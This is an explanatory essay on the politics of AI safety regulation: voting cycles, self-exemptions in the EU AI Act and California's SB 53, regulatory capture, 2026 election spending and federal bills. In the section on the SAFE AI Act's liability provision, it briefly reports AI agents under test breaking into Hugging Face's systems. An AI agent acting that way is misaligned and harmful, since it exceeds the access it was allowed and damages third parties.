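Suppose the nine developers have agreed that a rule will cover all of them, and only have to decide how many days of safety testing it will require before each release. Their preferred numbers are 0, 10, 20, 30, 45, 60, 90, 120 and 365, and each developer likes a proposal less the further it is from the number that developer prefers.

In this group, 45 days beats any other proposal. The developer that wants 45 is joined by the four that want more when the alternative is lower, and by the four that want less when it is higher. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle voter's choice wins in this way whenever the options lie along a single line and each voter has one favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

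A developer gains nothing by exaggerating here. If the strictest one demanded 1,000 days instead of 365, the median would still be 45, whereas the average of the nine numbers would rise from 82 to about 153. Hauser and colleagues relied on the same property in their experiment when they made everyone take the median proposal. But the median doesn't reflect how much each voter gains or loses, so it can be far from the level that satisfies Samuelson's test. It also leaves out people without a vote, such as the public that an AI disaster would harm.

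Black's result can fail if some voters rank the compromise last. Suppose three of nine developers prefer no rule, then a light rule, then a strict one. Three others prefer a light rule, then a strict one, then none. The last three think a light rule would cost money without making anyone safer, so they prefer a strict rule, then none, then a light one. No rule then beats the light rule by 6 to 3, the light rule beats the strict rule by 6 to 3, and the strict rule beats no rule by 6 to 3. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

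### Putting exemptions on the ballot

Majority votes on exemptions can cycle even when developers are identical and agree about the danger. In proposal X, developers 1 to 5 exempt themselves and the other four hold back. In proposal Y, developers 5, 7, 8 and 9 are exempt and the other five hold back. As before, each developer that holds back loses 6 and gives every developer a benefit of 1.

| Developer | Universal rule | Proposal X | Proposal Y | No rule |
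|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 12 | 15 | 0 |

X beats the universal rule by 5 to 4, because developers 1 to 5 each get 4 instead of 3. Y then beats X by 5 to 4. Developer 5 is exempt either way but prefers Y, because one more developer holds back under it. Developer 6 is never exempt, but it also votes for Y because the extra restraint reduces its loss from 2 to 1. The universal rule then beats Y by 5 to 4, which returns the developers to where they began.

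Whoever sets the order of votes can exploit this. A chair who wants no rule can first put the universal rule against X, then the winner against Y, then that winner against no rule. X wins the first round and Y wins the second. In the third, the five developers that Y would bind vote for no rule because they would get 0 instead of −1. Everyone ends up with 0, although all nine would have preferred the universal rule.

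This works only on shortsighted voters. Developers that look ahead will see that Y would lose to no rule in the last round, so choosing Y in the second round would leave the group with no rule. Developers 1 to 5 therefore stick with X, which then beats no rule by 5 to 4. The group avoids the worst outcome but still doesn't get the universal rule.

The universal rule is harder to defeat than the cycle might suggest. A proposal to exempt four or fewer developers benefits too few of them to pass, and if six or more are exempt, each gets 3 or less. Only a proposal that exempts exactly five can beat the universal rule, and it gets at most five votes. If every amendment needed six votes out of nine, no exemption could displace the universal rule. But the same requirement would also protect bad rules. If Y were already in force, the universal rule would get only five votes against it and fail.

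### What Arrow and McKelvey proved

In his impossibility theorem, from the early 1950s, Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of the following conditions. The method should work whatever rankings people hold and always produce a consistent order. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two, and no single person should decide every ranking. Majority voting meets most of these conditions but fails to produce a consistent order whenever a cycle occurs.

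Arrow's theorem does not show that cycles are common or that group decisions are meaningless. It doesn't apply where everyone's preferences are single-peaked, as with the days of testing. It also covers only methods that use rankings alone, so it does not rule out adding up the sizes of gains and losses. In the table, the universal rule has the highest total, at 27, followed by Y, X and no rule. But using totals requires developers to report their gains honestly, and they often have reason not to.

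The political scientist Richard McKelvey studied votes on policies that vary in several ways at once. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) assumes that each voter wants a policy as close as possible to their own ideal. It shows that a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless one policy beats all others, which is rare when policies vary in two or more ways. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends this result to much more varied preferences. The votes can even end at what McKelvey calls "Pareto dominated points", policies that are worse for everyone than some alternative. The chair's route from the universal rule to no rule is a small example of this.

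The theorems concern policies that can vary by small degrees, so they don't strictly cover a list of who is exempt. They come closer to covering a law that sets a separate testing period for each developer. With nine developers, that law has nine dimensions. A law that sets a single testing period for all of them has one dimension, and Black's result applies to it.

McKelvey proved only that a route exists. For a legislature to follow it, somebody would have to control the agenda, know everyone's preferences and face voters who do not look ahead. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, found that majority voting over such policies tends strongly towards the centre, so realistic agendas will probably end there. That is reassuring for disputes over how strict or broad a law should be, but it may be less so for exemptions, which work more like dividing a sum of money, where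 any majority can gain at the expense of the rest.

### Trading votes for exemptions

Developers can reach proposal X without a scheming chair. Under the universal rule, exempting one developer saves it 6, but every developer, including the exempt one, loses 1 in safety. The exempt developer gains 5 overall and the other eight lose 1 each, so the exemption fails by 8 to 1. But five developers can promise to vote for one another's exemptions. Each gains 5 from its own exemption and loses 4 from the other four, for a net gain of 1. The four developers outside the deal lose 5 each, so the group as a whole loses 15.

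James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed such deals in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In their best-known example, farmers vote on repairing local roads at everyone's expense. A bare majority can agree to repair only its own roads, and the other farmers pay for work that does nothing for them. Buchanan and Tullock thought vote trading could be useful, because it lets people who care strongly about one issue give way on others, but they also thought a bare majority could too easily push its costs onto everyone else. Requiring more votes reduces that danger but makes agreement slower and harder to reach, so they recommended weighing the danger against the difficulty of agreeing.

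### A ban on special treatment

Buchanan later proposed a more direct remedy. In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest*, he and Congleton argue that majority rule naturally leads to discrimination, and that constitutions should forbid majorities to treat different people or groups differently. They defend this ban partly on grounds of efficiency, because politicians who cannot hand out special favours have less reason to spend their time competing for them. In the nine-developer example, the ban would remove X and Y from the ballot, leaving a choice between the universal rule and no rule. The universal rule would win 9 to 0.

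The main objection is that developers differ, and some exemptions make sense. Suppose the ninth developer does so little dangerous work that its restraint is worth only 0.1 to each of the nine, but still costs it 6. If the rule covers everyone, each developer gets 2.1. If the ninth is exempt, it gets 8 and the others get 2. The total rises from 18.9 to 24 because the ninth developer's restraint costs 6 and produces only 0.9 in benefits. Yet the other eight would each lose 0.1 and, if selfish, would vote the exemption down. Majority voting can therefore reject a sensible exemption as well as pass a wasteful one. The ninth developer could win the others' support, for instance by paying each of them 0.2 or trading votes.

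A legislature can try to respect both the principle and the objection by exempting a class, such as every developer whose models fall below a certain level of ability. This applies the same test to everyone, but the people drawing the line often know which companies will fall on each side, and they can define the class to fit the companies they want to spare. An exemption is more likely to be fair if it covers only companies whose restraint would do little to reduce the danger. People who choose a line without knowing which side they will be on, like the participants behind the veil of ignorance, have no reason to draw it in their own favor.

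### Europe exempts its security services

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI, with stricter duties for riskier uses. National governments, meeting as the Council of the EU, negotiated it with the elected European Parliament. One of its widest exemptions concerns the governments themselves. The provision, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them.

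Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, traced the exclusion through more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors. In November 2022 the French representative insisted that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted it to cover any authority acting for national security, not just the armed forces. Eight other governments later backed the French position. Agence Europe also reported that the Council had added the exemption because several member states wanted it.

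The official justification for the exclusion, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, rests mainly on who has the authority to make rules. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and international law already governs the armed forces. These are serious reasons for the EU not to regulate, but they don't show that the systems are less dangerous. A security service's AI can make the same mistakes as a civilian one, and the service may have fewer outsiders checking it. According to Maggiore and colleagues, police who cite national security can use AI to watch demonstrations without the approval or public registration that the Act would otherwise require. The exclusion also covers private companies that supply the technology.

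Some legal limits remain despite the exemption. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) notes that a system used for both national security and ordinary policing still has to comply with the Act, so a supplier selling for both uses might need two versions. In 2020 the EU's highest court limited an older national security exception to activities that involve no private company. The new exclusion arguably conflicts with that ruling, and data protection law still applies to information that private companies have collected. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer whom Maggiore and colleagues interviewed, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions also protect people's rights.

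This exclusion is the clearest case of self-exemption in the two laws, because the governments that negotiated the restriction exempted their own security services from it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a wide-ranging amendment that took effect in July 2026, changes three other parts of the same article but not the exclusion.

### A dispute over Europe's own AI companies

In late 2023, the Act nearly failed because of a disagreement about foundation models. These are general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that an early plan for a code of conduct would have bound only major providers, most of them American. Because the plan would have exempted smaller European companies, a government that simply wanted restrictions on foreigners should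 have welcomed it.

Italy, France and Germany, the three largest EU countries, opposed any two-tier system. Their paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), asks for "mandatory self-regulation" of all foundation models. Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do, where it fails and how they tested it. A public body could check the cards, but developers would face no sanctions at first. They might be penalized later, but only if they repeatedly broke the code of conduct and failed to correct the problem.

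The Decoder reports that the governments feared customers would trust smaller European providers less if the code did not bind them. They also argued that the law should regulate uses of AI because the danger lies in how people use it, not in the technology itself. Both arguments are reasonable, but the proposal would also have kept the rules light for Europe's own leading developers, including the French company Mistral. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France and Germany later sought easier terms for the most powerful systems to protect their national champions.

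Under Buchanan and Congleton's principle, a government that can't exempt its own companies can still protect them by weakening the rule for everyone. The three governments' proposal treated every developer alike but left dangerous conduct almost unpunished. By the earlier deterrence condition, a selfish developer complies only if the expected penalty exceeds 5. Under the proposed code, that penalty would initially have been zero, apart from any damage to the developer's reputation.

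Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that the three governments wanted the AI Act to focus on general-purpose systems and their uses rather than the underlying models. The final Act instead puts basic duties on developers of general-purpose models and further duties on those whose models pose a "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Negotiators settled it in December 2023 after more than 37 hours of talks, and the member states approved the deal the following February. Negotiators can trade many concessions in a package that large, and outsiders can rarely tell which were exchanged for which.

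### Lighter duties for open models

The Act also exempts developers who let anyone download and modify their models from two duties. Under Article 53 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), they don't have to keep technical documentation for the regulator or supply information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, along with information about its design and use. Any developer that meets these conditions qualifies, from a university group to a large company.

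The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces justifies the relief on the grounds that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. It also treats them as already fairly transparent, because outsiders can examine them. That is a better argument for dropping paperwork than for tolerating danger, and the Act mostly limits it to that use, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 104* denies the relief to models that pose a systemic risk.

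The remaining danger comes from models below that line, or from models that turn out to be more dangerous than the regulator thought. Missing documentation makes it harder for the regulator to notice such a mistake before release. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or stop them from removing its safeguards.

None of the reasons given for the 2026 amendment concerns this relief. The amendment adds a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. Open-source developers are not exempt, though the measures expected of them after a release depend on what they can still control. This seems sensible, since it adjusts the measures to the developer while keeping the ban for everyone.

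### One exemption leads to requests for others

The 2026 amendment also created an exemption for machinery that contains AI. Under the original Act, such machines had to meet both the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and the EU's existing safety law for machines. In most respects, only the machinery law will now apply. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Germany pushed hard to limit the Act's effect on industry. The official reason was to avoid making manufacturers satisfy two overlapping laws.

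The exemption moves the duties from the Act to the machinery law. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into that law, to apply by August 2028, when the Act's requirements for AI in products will take effect. The machines would lack equivalent safeguards only if the Commission were late or wrote weaker requirements. If it does neither, the exemption saves money with little loss of safety.

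Other industries wanted the same treatment. Negotiators also considered exempting medical devices and toys but decided not to, according to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement how the EU AI Act changes*. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the change for machinery, saying it could save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, but complained that medical device makers had been left behind. Several governments had resisted a broader exemption for AI in products, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 define their 'red lines' for negotiations with European Parliament*. Governments have reason to resist even a harmless exemption if each one makes the next harder to refuse.

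Delays can also work as exemptions. The amendment postpones the Act's duties for most high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The duties for AI built into products move from August 2027 to August 2028, and those for other high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay applies to everyone but favors companies already in the market, because the Act lets them go on selling a high-risk system that was on the market before the deadline, without new obligations, as long as they don't significantly change its design. The later deadline protects more systems, while a company that enters the market after it with a similar product must comply from the start. The amendment also extends some of the Act's relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, on the grounds that a growing company shouldn't suddenly face rules written for very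 large ones.

### California draws the line by size

California's law on frontier AI, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), is narrower than the EU's and exempts companies mainly by size. It applies only to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliated companies, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report what they find when they assess their models. Covered developers with less revenue have to publish only basic information about each model, but they must still report serious safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

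The version of the bill that came before a committee in July 2025 had no revenue threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed one of $100 million to avoid overburdening small startups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million, one of several changes the committee said were meant "to address opposition concerns". The bill's opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and other business associations opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic, which the law would cover, supported it.

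Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had made a similar concession on an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed anyway. Transformer's *Wiener* reports that he limited SB 1047 to models costing at least $100 million to train and said he was "not looking to cover startups".

The September changes exempted some companies and weakened the rule for the rest. Raising the threshold helped only companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. Dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million helped the large developers that remained covered. The new maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of any such developer's annual revenue, so the deterrent is weak even if the state is certain to catch a violation.

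SB 53 explains its exemption by saying that it aims to monitor the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose a significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need another law. Computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do, while revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance. A startup with wealthy investors and no customers could therefore train a very capable model and still avoid the fuller duties. A company that can afford a training run above the computing threshold can probably also afford to write a safety plan, so the usual case for sparing startups is weaker here than in most industries.

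In its favour, the law does not exempt such a startup completely. CalMatters reported that Wiener told fellow legislators that smaller developers of frontier models would still have to disclose basic safety details. The threshold also stays at $500 million as the industry grows, so more developers will cross it over time. A separate provision excludes lawful federal government activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. This resembles the EU's security exclusion, although a state has little power over federal agencies anyway.

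Earlier versions of the bill would have let California's attorney general revise the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department can warn that the thresholds no longer match the danger, but only the legislature can change them, so companies that want to stay exempt can argue against each proposed change.

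## Who gains and who pays when AI is regulated

The business groups that opposed California's bill could work out what each clause would cost their members and send someone to every hearing. Few other Californians had a reason to follow the bill. This imbalance appears whenever a rule puts its costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits over millions of people.

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of nine AI companies $1 billion and be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The benefits come to $30 billion and the costs to $9 billion, so the rule passes Samuelson's test. But each company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to defeat it, if the money were likely to work. Nobody in the public would spend more than $100 to save it, and one person's letter would hardly affect the result. The companies also have a collective action problem, because a company that pays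 for lobbying helps its rivals too. But nine companies can split the cost of lobbying far more easily than 300 million people can.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

The economist George Stigler built a general theory on this imbalance in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He took from Mancur Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organise better than its customers (ProMarket, 2021). Voters have little reason to study a policy that costs each of them a few dollars. Political parties need votes and money, and an industry can offer both. If a politician refuses favours to ten industries, all ten will work to elect somebody else, and the people who mildly dislike each favour will not provide enough votes to keep the politician in office.

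Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. An industry usually prefers rules that keep new companies out over cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract new companies to share them. When Stigler wrote, the board that regulated American airlines had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Industries also use regulation against substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, Stigler found that weight limits were looser where railway journeys were longer and trucks were therefore less of a threat to the railways. Limits were also looser where more farmers had trucks and where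 the roads were better, so the railways were not the only group that influenced them.

Stigler's evidence on professional licensing was weaker. He expected large and urban occupations to obtain licences earlier, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. An essay in ProMarket argues that his most famous line is overstated. He acknowledged that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurt the industry they cover, but he treated them as exceptions.

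The economist Sam Peltzman proposed a softer version of Stigler's theory that suits safety rules better, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule can protect the public and still favour large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of business.

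### When a costly rule is good for business

Bruce Yandle, another economist, began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in 1976 and hoped to get rid of the wasteful ones. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls his surprise that companies did not always oppose expensive rules and sometimes feared he would remove them. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and so profit when the law closes bars on Sundays. Baptists support the same law because they think drinking is wrong, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass it. The Baptists can be entirely sincere, and the two groups never need to meet.

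A company can profit even from a rule that binds it. Suppose a large AI company makes a profit of 100 a year and three small ones make 8 each. A new rule requires a yearly safety audit that costs every company 10. The small companies would each lose 2 a year, so they close. If the large company picks up half of their former profit, it gains 12 and pays 10 for the audit, so its profit rises to 102.

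| | Profit with no rule | Every company pays 10 | Every company pays a tenth of its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 100 | 102 | 90 |
| Each small company | 8 | closes | 7.2 |

The large company should support the flat charge even if the audits make nobody safer. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The rule contains no exemption, so it passes Buchanan and Congleton's test of treating everyone alike, yet it hurts only the small companies. The large company's support depends on how many rivals close. If there were two small companies instead of three, it would gain 8, pay 10 and oppose the rule.

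### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors disagree about regulation, and in 2026 both sides put money into American elections. The first big group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 as a super PAC, a political organisation that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that it received $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and another $100 million had ties to one venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. Olson would have expected the largest contributions to come from those with the most at stake.

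A rival network, Public First, favours stricter rules. Scripps News reports that its nonprofit arm has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of it was spent on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Both companies stress that the groups are independent of them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI developers and their leading figures at more than $180 million before the midterms.

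The main dispute was over whether states should regulate AI. OpenAI wants only the federal government to do so, while Anthropic supports state laws such as California's. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker* reports that a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future opposed state rules and urged Congress to override them (pre-emption). A company can have an honest reason to want pre-emption, since complying with one law costs less than complying with fifty. But if the federal law is weak, pre-emption also frees the company from stricter state laws.

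By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, $21.3 million of it on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who had backed AI regulation, was running for Congress. The networks paid for advertising both for and against him, and he lost. They then became more cautious, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

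In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many were promising to investigate technology companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

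The result is consistent with Stigler's view that politicians ignore a majority's weak preferences but carry out its strong ones. It also shows that money has limited power once people care about an issue. Data centres may be a special case, though, because their demands on land, power and water fall on particular neighbourhoods, whose residents can organise. A small risk of worldwide disaster gives no neighbourhood a special reason to organise.

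### The bills before Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models. States could still have regulated how people use them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan's office said the override would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override state law so broadly. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

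The draft's safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. By December, Trahan had revised it and other members had proposed two stronger bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable change in what politicians will accept.

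| Bill | Who would test the models | What it would demand |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for harm to third parties, and limits on the growth of capabilities if the government requires them |

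The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the bills with support from both parties, and its one Republican backer is Celeste Maloy of Utah. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that a super PAC funded by the AI industry was advertising for Maloy before her primary, so the industry's money does not always go to opponents of strict rules. The bill would let the government issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

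The liability provision would change who pays for accidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was not an OpenAI customer, so customer complaints alone would give a developer little reason to prevent such attacks. If developers had to pay for damage like this, continuing dangerous work would cost them more. In the nine-developer example, the expected liability would have to exceed 5, the same threshold as a fine.

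### The charge that a slowdown would create a cartel

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress under rules that would bind every leading developer, and the heads of several rivals agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump responded by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler's theory suggests that industry leaders seek regulation when they expect that it won't bankrupt them.

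*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative, accuses Amodei of seeking a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit competition among themselves. It argues that heavy rules would shut out new companies, and that a slower race would let the leaders spend less on training without fear of being overtaken. It compares the antitrust waiver that Amodei wants for safety discussions to the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, which let American industries coordinate. It also suggests that the real target is cheap open models, many of them Chinese.

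A related worry is that a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, the journalist Bradley Olson (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the investor Bill Gurley have raised it. Whether they are right depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on some measure of ability and improve by 5 a year, while a follower's score 80 and improve by 10. Without a limit, the follower catches up in four years. If a rule caps everyone's improvement at 5 a year, the follower never catches up. But if the rule forbids any score above 110, the leader must stop improving after two years and the follower catches up after three.

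A cartel and a safety agreement are hard to tell apart by looking only at their members, who face the same collective action problem in both. But a cartel makes its customers pay more or accept a worse product, while a safety agreement also protects people outside the industry. An agreement to slow AI development could harm customers and protect the public at the same time, and a rule could be worth having even if its supporters profited from it.

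The claim that regulation would stifle start-ups does not fit the June draft well. ArcaMax reports that the draft required only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The original FRONTIER Act also tied its audits to a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN. Both resemble the proportional charge in the table more than the flat one. A slowdown could still protect the leading developers from one another and from large newcomers, and strict rules on open models could hurt small companies that build on them.

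Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, takes the accusation seriously but finds a weakness in it. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, and he argues that a company does not usually capture a regulator that is punishing it. This is partly persuasive, but a company on bad terms with the Pentagon can still shape a bill in Congress. The industry is also divided. Sinha reports that a proposal for a self-regulatory body failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump to object that it would entrench the top three laboratories. They evidently thought regulation would help some large companies at the expense of others.

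Bradley Olson notes that global markets dipped after the call for a slowdown. The dip doesn't show whether investors expected a profitable cartel or a real slowdown, because other companies' shares would be expected to fall in either case. A cartel should make its own members more valuable, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed on the stock market.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to the plan. He argues that it would cost rivals more than Anthropic because they would have to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already has. He also doubts that evaluators with desks inside a company will stay independent, because they may hope to work there. Karpf wants stronger government enforcement, whereas The American Conservative treats the prospect of a cartel as a reason to reject the rules. The suspicion that companies are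 shaping regulation for their own benefit can therefore lead people to support stricter rules or to oppose the rules altogether.

### Telling sincere support from strategic support

A company's speeches are poor evidence of its motives, since a sincere supporter of regulation and a strategic one would make the same speech. They would differ over the details of a rule. In the earlier table, the large company gains 2 from the flat charge and loses 10 from the proportional one. Suppose it also believes that the audits would save it 15 by preventing accidents. It will then support both versions but prefer the flat one. A company that only wants its rivals gone will oppose the rule if the charge is proportional.

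A company therefore reveals much more about itself by continuing to support the version that hurts it most than by preferring the cheaper one. For a leading AI developer, the version that hurts most might be a cap on capabilities that it would reach first, or government testers whom it does not pay. Supporting the SAFE AI Act's liability provision or asking Congress to shorten the 18-month delay would be better evidence than supporting another duty to publish a safety plan.

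By this standard, Anthropic's support for SB 53 is mild evidence of sincerity. The law spares most start-ups, so it does little to keep new companies out, but it may have required little that Anthropic was not already doing. The endorsements of September 2026 are weaker evidence. Sinha points out that none of them named a rate of progress, so the endorsers gave up nothing by making them.

Support for a restriction is also more credible if it lasts after the supporter's position changes, as it did for most of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil of ignorance. A developer that still wants a slowdown after falling behind cannot be trying to protect its lead. Records of private lobbying, like the documents that exposed France's part in the EU's security exemption, would also help to judge whether support is sincere. If a company praises a bill in public but privately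 asks legislators to remove its penalties, the private request is better evidence of what the company wants.

None of this is conclusive. A company might accept a costly rule to prevent a harsher one or to win over customers who worry about safety. A sincere company will often back rules that suit it, because it has probably already adopted the precautions it believes in.

### Whether the main obstacle is at home

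Most of the opposition described so far came from companies and investors inside the country that would pass the law. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger's *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) argues that domestic conflict of this kind is also the main obstacle to climate policy, and that free-riding between countries matters much less. On this view, governments do too little because domestic groups that would lose from action, such as the owners of coal mines, often defeat those that would gain.

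Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, summarise the test behind this claim. Aklin and Mildenberger reasoned that if free-riding were the main problem, governments would match one another's policies and would not act without a formal agreement to restrain free riders. Their review of climate policy supported neither prediction. Kennard and Schnakenberg reply that the standard models don't make these predictions, so the test cannot be evidence against those models.

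The nine-developer example supports them. A selfish developer in that example carries on whatever the others do, so it has no reason to match their restraint. The example also allows for some action. If a precaution costs a developer 0.5 and is worth 1 to each of the nine, every developer will take it without any agreement. Free-riding explains why each stops there and refuses the precaution that costs 6. Likewise, a country that cuts its emissions a little, whatever others do, may still be free-riding on the rest.

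The criticism removes one argument against the free-rider explanation without showing that the explanation is true. In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintain that its defenders still have no evidence for it. With Mark Buntaine, they ran three experiments in ten countries with high emissions, described in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger 2023). Only unconditional pledges raised support for climate action abroad. If people were holding back mainly for fear of acting alone, a conditional promise to act if they did should have raised their support too.

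Much of what happened with AI policy in Washington in 2026 fits their account. A federal law could bind every developer in the country at once, so Congress had no reason to hesitate over free-riding among American companies. The arguments over pre-emption were about which companies would face which rules. Between June and December, the main bills dropped pre-emption and two new ones became much stricter. An alarming accident and an election seem to explain these changes better than anything another country did.

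Rivalry between countries is a bigger obstacle to regulating AI than to protecting the climate. A country that cuts its emissions may lose some industry, but one that slows its AI development may also fear military defeat. Sinha quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A company that would lose money under a domestic rule can appeal to that fear by warning that China will overtake the United States, whether or not this is its real objection. To test whether the company is really worried about foreign free-riding, legislators could ask if it would accept the same rule if China were bound too.

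Another check is to look at measures with mostly domestic benefits, since free-riding by other countries cannot explain why those fail. Saxena reports that eleven bills split from the June draft cleared the House Science Committee that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. That draft dealt largely with matters such as research funding, cybersecurity and teacher training. China did not contribute to the bills' delay, and lobbyists may not have contributed much either. Obernolte, who wrote the bills with Trahan, blamed a "frustratingly slow process."

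## When racing is the best reply and when trust is the obstacle

A company that would accept a rule if China accepted it too is asking for assurance. Whether assurance could end a race depends on what each developer would do if it knew its rivals had stopped. If it would stop too, the obstacle is trust, but if it would use the chance to get ahead, a rival's promise only makes racing more attractive.

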